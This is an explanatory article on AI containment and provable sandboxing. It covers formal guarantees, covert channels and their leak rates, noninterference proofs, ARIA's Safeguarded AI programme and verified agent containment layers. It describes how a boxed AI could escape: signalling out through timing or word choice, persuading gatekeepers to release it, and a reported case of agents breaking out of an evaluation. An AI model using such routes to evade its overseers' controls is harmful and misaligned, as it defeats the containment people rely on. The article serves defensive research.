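# Can a Secure Box Provably Contain a Dangerous AI System?

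## Boxes, guarantees and the containment argument

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, is the practice of running an AI system inside a computing environment that limits what the system can affect. This environment is called a box or sandbox. Some researchers hold that a dangerous system is safe to run once there is a mathematical proof that its box is secure. Others hold that no such proof can exist, or that any such proof would establish something other than safety.

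Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into computer networks. To find out how good it is at this, and what it does when its instructions leave room for choice, the developer has to run it and give it something to attack, because nobody can reliably work out a neural network's behaviour from the huge table of numbers it consists of. So the developer wants to run it in a box that nothing can get out of, and wants to be certain of that before the first run. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, describe the same problem for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most tasks). Testing is the main way to learn what such a system can do and what it is after, but a test to find out whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe.

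### What a box is

A box leaves a few chosen channels open and closes the rest. A web browser runs each page's code in a box, so the page can draw on the screen but can't read the user's documents. For the network-attacking model, the box might be a virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) on hardware with no network connection. Researchers would set tasks and read results through a single text channel.

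Babcock and colleagues want a box to do more than contain the system inside it. It should protect the logs, so that a programmer who opens a debugger sees the computation that took place. If the system can edit those logs, the box is useless for studying anything, even if nothing escapes. The box should also stop separate experiments from signalling to each other and let staff restore the hardware to a clean state after every test. In 2016 they knew of no software that met all their requirements, but they thought existing techniques and a few new components could meet them.

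Boxing is a form of capability control, which limits what an AI system can do. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished this from motivation selection, which shapes what the system wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists three other kinds of capability control alongside boxing, namely incentives (arranging the system's situation so that it benefits from cooperating), stunting (limiting its abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down if it crosses some line). *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) tabulates Bostrom's options for motivation selection as programming in ethical principles, teaching the system to stay within set constraints, giving it procedures for choosing better moral rules, and adding AI to something already benign,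 such as a human brain.

To prove something about a system's motives, one has to define a good motive mathematically and then find it inside the network. A proof about a box requires neither step, which is most of the appeal of boxing. The prover can treat whatever is inside as an unknown and possibly hostile program and still establish something about what comes out. However, as Bostrom notes, a system has to interact with the world to be useful, so the builders of any useful box must deliberately leave at least one opening in it.

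### What a mathematical guarantee is

A guarantee of this kind is a theorem, and theorems are about mathematical objects. Nobody can prove a theorem about a rack of servers. What people can do is write down a formal model, meaning a mathematical description of the box: its possible states, the steps that lead from one state to another, and the events that count as forbidden. They then prove that, under certain assumptions, no series of steps reaches a forbidden event. If M[p] stands for the model with program p running inside it, the theorem has this form:

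*Given the assumptions, for every program p and every run r of M[p], r contains no forbidden event.*

The theorem is strong because it covers "every program p", including programs far cleverer than the person who proved it. A test covers only the programs and inputs that somebody thought to try. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their whole case on the point that a system can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They add that a machine can check a finished proof reliably and with little computation, so it doesn't matter if an untrustworthy AI found it.

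Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, break the idea into three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The researchers also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, where even that cannot be obtained, an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing resources grow. All of these results are relative to the world model.

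A toy example shows how much that phrase can matter. A company runs an untrusted program that may read files only in the folder `/work`. A guard between the program and the disk lets a file request through only if the file's path begins with `/work/`. The engineers model a path as a string of characters and correctly prove that every path the guard lets through begins with `/work/`, whatever the program does.

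Then the program requests `/work/../keys/master`. The string begins with `/work/`, so the guard lets it through. But the operating system takes `..` to mean "go up one level" and returns the master key from the neighboring `/keys` folder. The theorem is still true after the leak because it covers only the strings, not the files the engineers cared about.

The engineers can fix this with a new guard that checks where each path really leads before allowing access, and they can prove the matching theorem. But a colleague might, for convenience, give one of the key files a second name inside `/work`, which Unix-like systems allow. The path doesn't lead outside the folder, so the guard lets the program read the key file. Somebody might also save a list of passwords in `/work` itself, and the program could then read them even though the guard works exactly as intended.

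Babcock and colleagues describe this gap between principle and practice in real software. In principle, a program that contains no calls to network functions can't open a network connection, however clever the AI it implements. In practice it sometimes can, because much real code is written in languages such as C++, where common bugs corrupt memory in ways an attacker can exploit, and programs in safer languages usually call libraries that aren't safe.

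The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for a proof to hold for the real system. For the folder guard, it includes the operating system's handling of paths, the compiler that turned the guard into machine code, the processor and memory, the software that checked the proof, and the colleagues who have permission to add file names. With the proof, the engineers rely on this list instead of on the guard's own logic. That is a gain if the list is shorter or easier to inspect than what they had to trust before.

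A checker is any procedure that passes or rejects a program or a single request. It is sound if it never passes an unsafe case, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. A guard that refuses every path containing `..` is incomplete, because it rejects harmless paths such as `/work/drafts/../notes`, but few users would mind. A safety guarantee requires soundness, while incompleteness makes a checker less useful. Both properties are relative to what the model counts as unsafe, so even the first folder guard was sound by its own definition of unsafe.

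### Three claims that run together

Arguments about containment often slide between "nothing forbidden leaves", "no harm results" and "the system is safe to build".

"Nothing forbidden leaves" is a claim about events at the edge of the box, checked against a list written in advance. A theorem can prove it for the box as modeled. "No harm results" is a claim about the world outside, including what people do with whatever the box lets through. Suppose the network-attacking model writes up a flaw in widely used server software, as its developer asked. The write-up leaves through the approved text channel and a careless team member forwards it, so harm may well follow even though nothing forbidden left the box.

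The claim that "the system is safe to build" is broader still. Thieves might copy the model from storage, its developer might release it a year later, or a competitor might build the same system without a box. *Superintelligence 13* raises the competitor problem for boxing, stunting and tripwires. These methods seem to stall a superintelligence without letting anyone use it safely at full capacity, so a less careful group's unconstrained system could overtake it. Tegmark and Omohundro also see this problem, and they propose a much larger undertaking than a box, a global industry standard under which powerful hardware runs only code that carries a proof of compliance.

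Some of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from this slide. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise allows it to act. This definition requires a checker that is both sound and complete, which they argue no algorithm can be for arbitrary programs. Even if they are right, the folder guard is unaffected, because it never has to predict what a program will do or whether anyone will get hurt.

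Tegmark and Omohundro combine containment with requirements of a different kind. They write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and never run a version that doesn't provably obey them. "Never escapes" could go on a list of forbidden events at the edge of a box. "Never lies" and "never invents bioweapons" depend on what the system's outputs mean, so it is far harder to define either in a way that a verifier could use. They do propose starting with easier and better-specified targets, such as provable computer security, before anyone tries to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct".

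### The argument in four premises

The case for a provably secure box is easiest to examine as four premises and a conclusion. This is a reconstruction, since none of the works discussed here presents the argument in this form, and a defender might want to reword a premise.

1. Coverage: every way in which the boxed system can affect the outside appears in the formal model of the box.
2. Proof: in the formal model, no forbidden event occurs, whatever the boxed system does.
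3. Policy: the events that the box permits do no unacceptable harm, singly or together.
4. Upkeep: the box in use is the box that the engineers modelled, and it stays so.

Conclusion: while the system runs in the box, it does no unacceptable harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Suppose the boxed system caused unacceptable harm. It must have done so through some effect on the outside. By coverage, the model includes that effect, and by upkeep, the model still describes the actual machine. The proof premise rules out the effect if it was forbidden, and the policy premise rules out the harm if the effect was permitted. The conclusion covers harm only while the system stays in the box. A developer who wants to show that the system is safe to build needs further premises about theft, release and competitors.

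In the folder example, the proof premise held throughout, but the `..` trick broke coverage, the colleague's second file name broke upkeep, and the saved passwords broke policy. Confidence that all four premises hold can likewise be no higher than confidence in the least certain one. If a developer is 99.9999% sure of the theorem but only 95% sure that nobody has altered the box since, the argument supports at most 95% confidence in its conclusion.

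Tegmark and Omohundro claim outright that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. Dalrymple and colleagues are more guarded. They make it a condition that the world model include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing more than reality does, which leaves open whether anyone can meet that condition. Babcock and colleagues give some reasons to worry. A computer cut off from every network still emits radio signals, which a program could shape by adjusting details of its computation, and a disk's free space still holds deleted files.

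To support the proof premise, Tegmark and Omohundro can cite seL4, a small operating-system core whose properties have been formally proved through what they call "gargantuan effort". They expect AI to make such work fast. Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would fall outside them. This objection applies to verifying the AI itself, but it is much less clear that it applies to verifying only the box. Tegmark and Omohundro want to verify both, and they expect that the powerful proof-carrying programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. Their programme is therefore quite different from putting a present-day language model in a sandbox.

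The policy premise has the fewest defenders. Babcock and colleagues say that the container supplies only the mechanism, and developers have to choose the policy. They think the policy should become stricter as the system gets smarter. Past some level of intelligence, people shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI, and past a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation.

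Babcock and colleagues worry about how ordinary staff behaviour affects the upkeep of a box. A developer might, for example, add an unplanned connection to get around a technical problem. Tegmark and Omohundro answer with what they call provable meta-contracts, formal rules enforced by secure hardware that govern who may create or change the other rules.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled and reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can verify the source code of a fixed tic-tac-toe program and control the program completely. The network-attacking model in its box falls somewhere in the very wide range between these two cases.

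### A short history

Doubts about confinement came before any serious attempt to prove it. Vinge, a mathematician, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could embed superhuman machines in rules or physical confinement and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being shut in your house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times slower than you do. Over years of your own time, he wrote, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. This attacks the policy premise described above, since the advice goes out by the permitted channel. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, raised a similar worry by playing a boxed AI and talking human gatekeepers into releasing him. Academic work picked up from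 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers raised the problem of a "leakproof" singularity. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to formalise the problem and proposed a confinement protocol that might delay the harm. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even there. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) published guidelines for sandboxing software that aimed at a certain level of safety during research, well short of a guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues' impossibility argument, first public in 2016, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). The question returned in 2026 as laboratories' own test environments failed. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported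 in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face from inside a cyber evaluation.

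## Confinement, covert channels and noninterference

Computer scientists worked on boxing untrusted programs decades before any AI system needed it. They called the problem confinement. They gave "nothing gets out" several exact definitions and showed what a system must give up to meet each one.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) sets out the problem by describing a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to somebody else. For example, the service might work out tax bills. The customer can stop the service from opening files it doesn't need, but the service must see the customer's income to do its job, and it might pass the figures on to its owner. If the service gets the tax wrong, the customer at least has the wrong answer as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

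Lampson wanted a way to confine an arbitrary program so that it can't leak, whatever its author intended. He didn't ask that every program keep working under confinement. Some would break, and some would get caught trying to escape. He sorted the ways out into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file or a message to another program.
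- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner has to get a copy and the amount can encode data. A fixed format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which slows its neighbors down in a pattern, and a neighbor that times its own work can read the pattern. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero.

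In an AI box, the service is the model, and the developer may worry more about harm to outsiders than about lost data. Both require something to cross the boundary, so Lampson's list of channels still applies. His setting is harsher in one respect, because the service's owner is already outside, knows the signaling code and is waiting to listen. A pattern in a computer's workload does nothing by itself, so a boxed model that signals this way needs a receiver, such as another copy of itself in a neighboring experiment or a person who wants it to escape.

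Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. He thought this would work but called it "quite impractical", since even opening a file means calling the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others if they are confined too, or if the customer trusts them. Nobody can confine the core of the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and it has to block every possible leak. The coverage premise, that every channel has been identified, was already the weak point in 1973. Lampson conceded that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he assumed for the sake of argument that his handful of examples was complete.

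Lampson proposed closing the legitimate and covert channels by masking, which means that the customer determines everything that goes into them. For instance, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, and the service's owner can only accept or reject the job. The operating system must make the program's behavior match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating fake disk traffic. For a boxed model, masking would mean that the operator fixes in advance how long each answer takes, how many characters it has and how much processor time the model appears to use. Lampson warned that enforcement might take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit how fast the covert channels can leak.

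Confinement differs from access control, which determines which operations a program may perform on which objects. The folder guard that checks file paths is an example of access control. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, observed that covert channels occur even in systems whose access rules appear secure, because a computer leaks information through more than its files. Even the error message that denies access to a file can carry a signal. Access rules also depend on how people interpret their terms. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) shows that swapping the meanings of "observe" and "alter" makes a well-known military access model obviously insecure, even though its rules are still obeyed. A box therefore needs a condition on the flow of information itself, whatever mechanism enforces it.

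### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined that condition in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a computer as a machine that takes commands one at a time, each from a particular user, and shows each user some output. One user doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second can see.

Let C be the confined party and O an outside observer. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let *w*∖C be the same sequence with C's commands deleted. Write view(*w*) for what O sees after *w*. Then C does not interfere with O if and only if

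*view(w) = view(w∖C), for every sequence w.*

This has to hold for every *w*, and therefore for every program C might run, however clever. If it does, O can't tell whether C is switched on. Detecting interference requires comparing two runs, one with C's commands and one without. No single event in a log therefore amounts to a violation, whereas you can catch a program opening a forbidden file by looking at one run.

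There are infinitely many sequences to check, which sounds hopeless. Goguen and Meseguer's later "unwinding theorem" gets around this, and Rushby gives a clean version of it. The prover groups together the machine states that look the same to O, then checks individual steps:

- *Output consistency*: if two states look the same to O, they give O the same output.
- *Step consistency*: if two states look the same to O and the same command runs in both, the resulting states look the same to O.
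- *Local respect*: a command from C leaves the machine in a state that looks the same to O as before.

These conditions are enough because they keep two machines looking alike to O when one runs *w* and the other runs *w*∖C from the same starting state. When C issues a command, only the machine running *w* moves, and local respect keeps the two alike. When anyone else issues a command, both machines move, and step consistency keeps them alike. Output consistency then guarantees that O sees the same thing on both at the end. A person or a proof checker can verify conditions like these for a real operating-system kernel such as seL4.

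How much the definition guarantees depends on what the formal model includes in "what O sees". Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function covers all the information the system gives its users. They note that users can presumably learn things in other ways outside the system, which they don't try to describe. If the model's outputs include the characters on a screen but not the time at which each appears, a system can be proved to satisfy noninterference and still leak everything through a timing channel. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages of work, of which they consider only the last purely mathematical: finding out what security a community needs, expressing it formally, modeling the system, and verifying the model.

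### A shared lock

A small machine shows how the property fails and how to restore it. C and O share a device that only one of them can use at a time, and a lock records who has it. C can take the lock or release it. O can try to take the lock, and the machine returns "ok" or "busy". If the result is "ok", O immediately releases the lock.

Let *w* be "C takes the lock, O tries the lock". O sees "busy" in *w* but would see "ok" if C's command were deleted, so C interferes with O. The local respect condition fails because taking the lock moves the machine between two states that O can tell apart.

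C can now send any message by holding the lock for a 1 and leaving it free for a 0. Lampson gives a complete protocol that uses locks on three files. One file carries the data, and the other two signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived, so the programs don't need a shared clock. He counted locks as storage, since a lock is in effect a one-bit variable. Later writers usually call this a covert storage channel, as opposed to a covert timing channel, which carries information in how long something takes.

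The machine can be repaired with a clock that divides time into 10-millisecond slots, alternating between C and O. The machine always answers "ok" in O's slots and "wait" in C's slots, whether or not C is using the device. At the end of every slot, it takes the lock back and wipes the device. What O sees now depends only on the clock, so deleting C's commands doesn't change it and noninterference holds. The clock must run independently of C, because if it advanced whenever C issued a command, C could shift O's slots and reopen the channel.

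This slows access to the device. Before, O could use the device whenever C was idle. Now O gets it half the time and waits an average of 2.5 milliseconds per request, even if C never uses it. With ten users and ten slots, each user gets the device a tenth of the time and waits about 40 milliseconds on average. The machine can't give O the slots that C leaves unused, because that would reveal to O that C was idle.

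For locked files, Lampson suggested using extra storage. If somebody writes to a file that the confined program is reading, the system gives the confined program a private copy, so the writer can't tell that the file was in use. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe the problems this approach causes in databases. The system keeps old versions of records so that a secret program can read them unnoticed, but because storage is finite, it may delete a version before the program reads it. The system also can't return a real acknowledgement, because its timing would be a channel, so the sender never learns whether a message arrived.

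Moskowitz and Kang conclude that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels completely. Their examples involve parties who have to work together on one database. Containing an AI can be easier, because a laboratory can give a dangerous model its own computer, with no shared disk or lock. That removes most of Lampson's examples, but the model could still leak information through the machine's physical effects, as researchers have measured, and through the answers it gives.

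### Bits per second

If a channel is impractical to close, the next best thing is to know how fast it can leak information. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information. Millen connected this measure, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, with noninterference. He proved that if C doesn't interfere with O, no information flows from C to O, provided that C's inputs are independent of everyone else's.

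The converse is false, because a system can violate noninterference even when O learns nothing about C. Millen shows this with a machine that holds a single bit, which everyone can see and any command from any user flips. C interferes with O, since one flip changes what O sees. But if a third user also flips the bit, and O has no idea whether that user's total number of flips is odd or even, O learns nothing about C. If O can guess odd or even correctly 90% of the time, the channel carries about 0.53 bits per look. Millen calls noninterference pessimistic because it allows for an attacker who knows or controls all the other inputs. That pessimism seems right for a box around a system that may be good at predicting its surroundings.

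The practical threat from a covert channel depends on how many bits per second it can carry. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) describes a channel in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix. The system keeps a table of open files with limited space. The sender fills the table to send a 1 or frees an entry to send a 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file. On a desktop computer of the time, an average bit took 3.05 milliseconds to set, 12.1 to read and reset, and 6 to switch between the two programs and back, for a total of 21.15 milliseconds, or about 47 bits per second. A similar channel that used directories carried only about half a bit per second, because removing a directory was slow. Both figures are for old hardware, and the same methods generally run faster on faster machines.

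*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, classifies a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings.

A leak of one bit per second adds up to about 31.5 million bits, or 3.9 megabytes, over a year. Whether that is a lot depends on what the leak is for. The table lists a 256-bit encryption key, a message of 140 characters at 8 bits each, and the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, which fill 200 gigabytes.

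| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1 bit per 10 seconds | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Short message | 1,120 | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Model weights | 1.6 trillion | 507,000 years | 51,000 years | 507 years |

A limit of 1 bit per second is an excellent defense against a model copying itself out through the covert channel, but it does almost nothing to stop the model from leaking a password or sending a prearranged signal such as "start now", which needs only one bit. The limit has to cover the box as a whole because, as the National Computer Security Center points out, a sender can use several channels in parallel and add up their rates.

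Even a channel with zero capacity can leak short messages. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one tick, the second two, the third four, and so on. Capacity is a long-run average, which here falls to zero, yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterward also has zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang propose that designers also state a "small message criterion", which specifies what length of message may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. For an AI box this is often more useful than capacity, since a developer worried about a stolen key needs to know how long the first 256 bits take to leak.

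Reducing a covert channel's capacity can slow legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang analyze a database in which fifteen users must all approve an update, so a program inside one user's account can send a 1 by voting no and a 0 by voting yes. The designers can add noise to this channel by making every user vote no at random some of the time. In this model, a 10% chance of a random no cuts the channel's capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but a legitimate update then takes about five attempts on average instead of one. A 35% chance cuts the capacity to about 0.002 bits per attempt but raises the average to about 640 attempts.

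The Defense Department guideline also recommends an audit trail for channels that are impractical to close. Wherever possible, a trusted system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it. Unlike confinement, this monitoring does not prevent leaks. Someone must have identified the channel beforehand and must read the log in time, which is difficult if the key can leak in four minutes. The log may also show nothing unusual because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working correctly. Still, an audit can catch a leak that continues for weeks, and it reduces performance far less than a fixed schedule does.

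### Letting answers out

Under strict noninterference, an operator sees the same thing whether or not the model runs, and so cannot get an answer from it. A useful box therefore needs one deliberate exception that lets answers out, with noninterference enforced everywhere else.

Rushby studied the same structure in a device that encrypts network messages. Plain-text messages come in on the "red" side. Their bodies must pass through the encryption unit, while their headers, which must stay readable so that the network can route the messages, pass through a separate bypass. On the "black" side, the device recombines the headers and encrypted bodies and sends them onto the network. The designer wants to prove that nothing gets from red to black except through those two components. Plain noninterference can't express this, because it forbids red from affecting black at all, even through the encryption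 unit. Allowing red to affect black doesn't work either, because that would also permit direct leaks.

The solution, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, changes which commands are deleted. The earlier machine gains a release point R, so that C may affect R and R may affect O, but C may not affect O directly. The goal is now that nothing leaves C except through R. The test deletes from *w* only those commands of C that are not followed by a command of R, and requires that O's view stay the same. For example, C might write an answer, R release it, C take the lock, and O look. The write comes before a release, so it stays in the sequence and may affect what O sees. The lock command comes after the last release, so it is deleted, and the machine fails the test if taking the lock changes what O sees.

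Experts needed several attempts to state this correctly. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment was wrong, as they recognized, and he argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was wrong too. An earlier method, which removes the permitted channels from the design and shows that the remaining parts are isolated, also had a subtle flaw. Rushby had a computer check his own theorem, which guards against errors in the proof but can't establish whether the definition captures what people wanted.

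In this case the definition restricts when C's commands may affect O, but not how much each release carries, so a release point that copied the model's entire memory onto the operator's screen would satisfy it. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. For an AI box, that problem is the policy premise.

Some of the work is still ordinary engineering. If R passes on each answer as soon as the model finishes, the model can signal by finishing early or late, so R should send answers at fixed times. R should also pad them to a fixed length so that the model can't signal through length. Traffic into the box needs similar care, because each question must be acknowledged and the model might control the timing of the acknowledgement. Moskowitz and Kang's pump stores incoming messages in a buffer and sends the acknowledgements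 itself. It varies their timing at random around the receiver's recent average response time, which hides most of the signal without slowing the sender down much.

The answers themselves are much harder to limit. A report of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, takes up 24,000 bits, which a covert channel of 1 bit per second would need almost seven hours to carry. Some of that capacity can carry a hidden message through the choice of words. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, suggest adding noise to the model's intended outputs to destroy such messages. They also want protocols that provably keep an AI from sending anything complex enough to manipulate the staff, but they leave open how much information such a protocol could let through. An oracle with only a few possible answers stays well below any plausible limit, but the network-attacking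 model does not, because its developer wants a readable account of a software flaw.

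## Proofs that hold whatever the boxed system does

The case for provable containment is strongest when every proof is like a proof of noninterference, which establishes a property of the box and requires no assumptions about the system inside.

One simple proof of this kind comes from chess. A bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same color. The proof relies only on the rules of chess, so it holds regardless of how skilled the players are or how they think. It also assumes that they follow the rules. A player who picks up the bishop and puts it on a dark square hasn't refuted the proof, because it covers only legal moves.

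Tegmark and Omohundro write that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible, just as a chess bishop stays on its color however good the player is. This separates proofs from most other ways of making AI safe. People who attack a system to find its faults may miss a trick that a cleverer system would find, and a model that hides its reasoning may fool a monitor that reads it. Such methods tend to get weaker as the system gets stronger. Tegmark and Omohundro also think that where there is no proof of safety, a malicious AGI will very likely find the hole.

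Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the running time of a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. The checker takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro divide making a verified program into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. They expect AI to take over most of this work but want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

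They would put such checks in many places besides the edge of a box. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof that the job was safe. That requires a formal definition of a safe job, which is hard to write. The designer of a box can start with something simpler, such as a list of the files that a program may read.

In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues (world model, specification and verifier), a box also needs a much smaller world model than most applications, because the model has to describe little more than the box. The AI inside is harder to model, since nobody can accurately describe a large neural network's behavior. Over-approximation avoids this problem by using a model that allows everything the real system could do and possibly more. A bridge engineer over-approximates by assuming that every truck carries the heaviest legal load. If the bridge holds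 in that model, it holds under ordinary traffic. For a boxed AI, the simplest over-approximation assumes that the AI may attempt anything the box gives it a way to attempt.

### The British programme

The UK research agency ARIA funds work on guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a checker that blocks any output without a valid proof.

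The plan has since changed a good deal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for it because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service. It concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

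Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 was for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify today, with a separate track for teams that would attack them.

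As of mid-2026 the programme was building tools and had no gatekeeper for powerful AI. Those tools could still help with containment, because a box consists largely of ordinary software. In 2025 Dalrymple's favored demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. A similar firewall could also stand between a boxed model and everything outside.

### A procedure that may return anything

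A language model by itself only produces text. In an AI agent, ordinary software around the model, called an agentic framework, reads the text, works out which action it specifies and carries out that action. The workshop paper *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes verifying this framework, which it calls the containment layer, rather than the model. The method has four steps.

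The first step is to fix the types of action the framework accepts, such as "read the file at this path" or "call the tool with this name". Each type has set arguments. A small piece of code turns the model's raw text into one of these typed actions.

Moon and Varshney write the containment layer in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. They declare the AI as a procedure that returns an action and leave the procedure's body empty, so the verifier must account for every value of the action type. Specialists call this over-approximation "havoc". The AI may choose each action based on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose at random, but each run still produces some sequence of actions, and the proof covers every sequence.

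In the third step, Moon and Varshney describe what gets out. When the layer receives an action *a* in state *s*, it emits a boundary event *e* and moves to a new state *s′*. The boundary event represents the effect on the outside, such as a file read or a tool call. If the layer rejects the action, the event has no effect. A policy determines whether each combination of *s*, *a*, *e* and *s′* is acceptable. Moon and Varshney include the event in the policy so that the theorem restricts what the layer emits as well as what it writes in its log.

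Finally they compare two machines. One is an abstract machine, simple enough that people can see what it does and prove that it obeys its policy for every sequence of actions. The other, the implementation, describes the working program in detail. Write *m ~ i* if the abstract state *m* corresponds to the implementation's state *i*. The implementation refines the abstract machine if three conditions hold:

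- *R1, start*: the two initial states correspond.
- *R2, step*: suppose *m ~ i*, and the implementation can go from *i* to *i′* on action *a* while emitting some event. Then the abstract machine can go from *m* to some *m′* on the same action while emitting a corresponding event, and *m′ ~ i′*.
- *R3, safety*: whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the implementation's step satisfies its own policy.

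The soundness theorem is then:

*If the abstract machine obeys its policy on every sequence of actions, and the implementation refines it, then every step of the implementation obeys the implementation's policy, whatever chooses the actions.*

The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the implementation with any AI. By R1, the implementation and the abstract machine start in corresponding states. By R2, each implementation step from corresponding states has a matching abstract step that leaves the states corresponding. Applying R2 to each step in turn builds a run of the abstract machine with exactly the actions that the AI chose. The abstract machine satisfies its policy on every sequence of actions, and by R3 the result also holds for each step of the implementation.

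For example, an agent might be allowed to spend at most £100 of its owner's money. Its only action is *pay(x)*, where *x* is a positive whole number of pounds. The abstract machine tracks the total spent, *t*, which starts at 0, and makes a payment only if *t + x* is at most 100. The implementation tracks the remaining budget, *r*, which starts at 100, and pays only if *x* is at most *r*. Two states correspond if *t + r = 100*. R1 holds because 0 + 100 = 100. R2 holds because, in corresponding states, *t + x* is at most 100 exactly when *x* is at most *r*, so the machines either both pay or both refuse. A payment adds *x* to *t* and subtracts it from *r*, so their sum stays at 100. R3 holds because a total of at most 100 means a remaining budget of at least 0. The agent therefore cannot spend more than £100 through this layer, however intelligent it is and whatever payments it requests.

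The words "through this layer" are needed because the theorem covers only events in the model. To extend the result to the deployed system, Moon and Varshney add a corollary that also assumes every externally visible effect corresponds to a modeled event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is the same as the coverage premise, and the Dafny proof does not establish it. If the agent has seen the owner's card number and can reach a shopping site without going through this layer, the £100 budget does not limit what it can spend there.

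The trusted base therefore includes the boundary between the layer and the real effects. It also includes the policy, the definitions of which states and events correspond, the code that supplies typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler, which are far larger programs than a 300-line proof checker. It doesn't include the model, its prompts or its training, which is a substantial gain for a developer who can't interpret a neural network.

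### A small test and a warning

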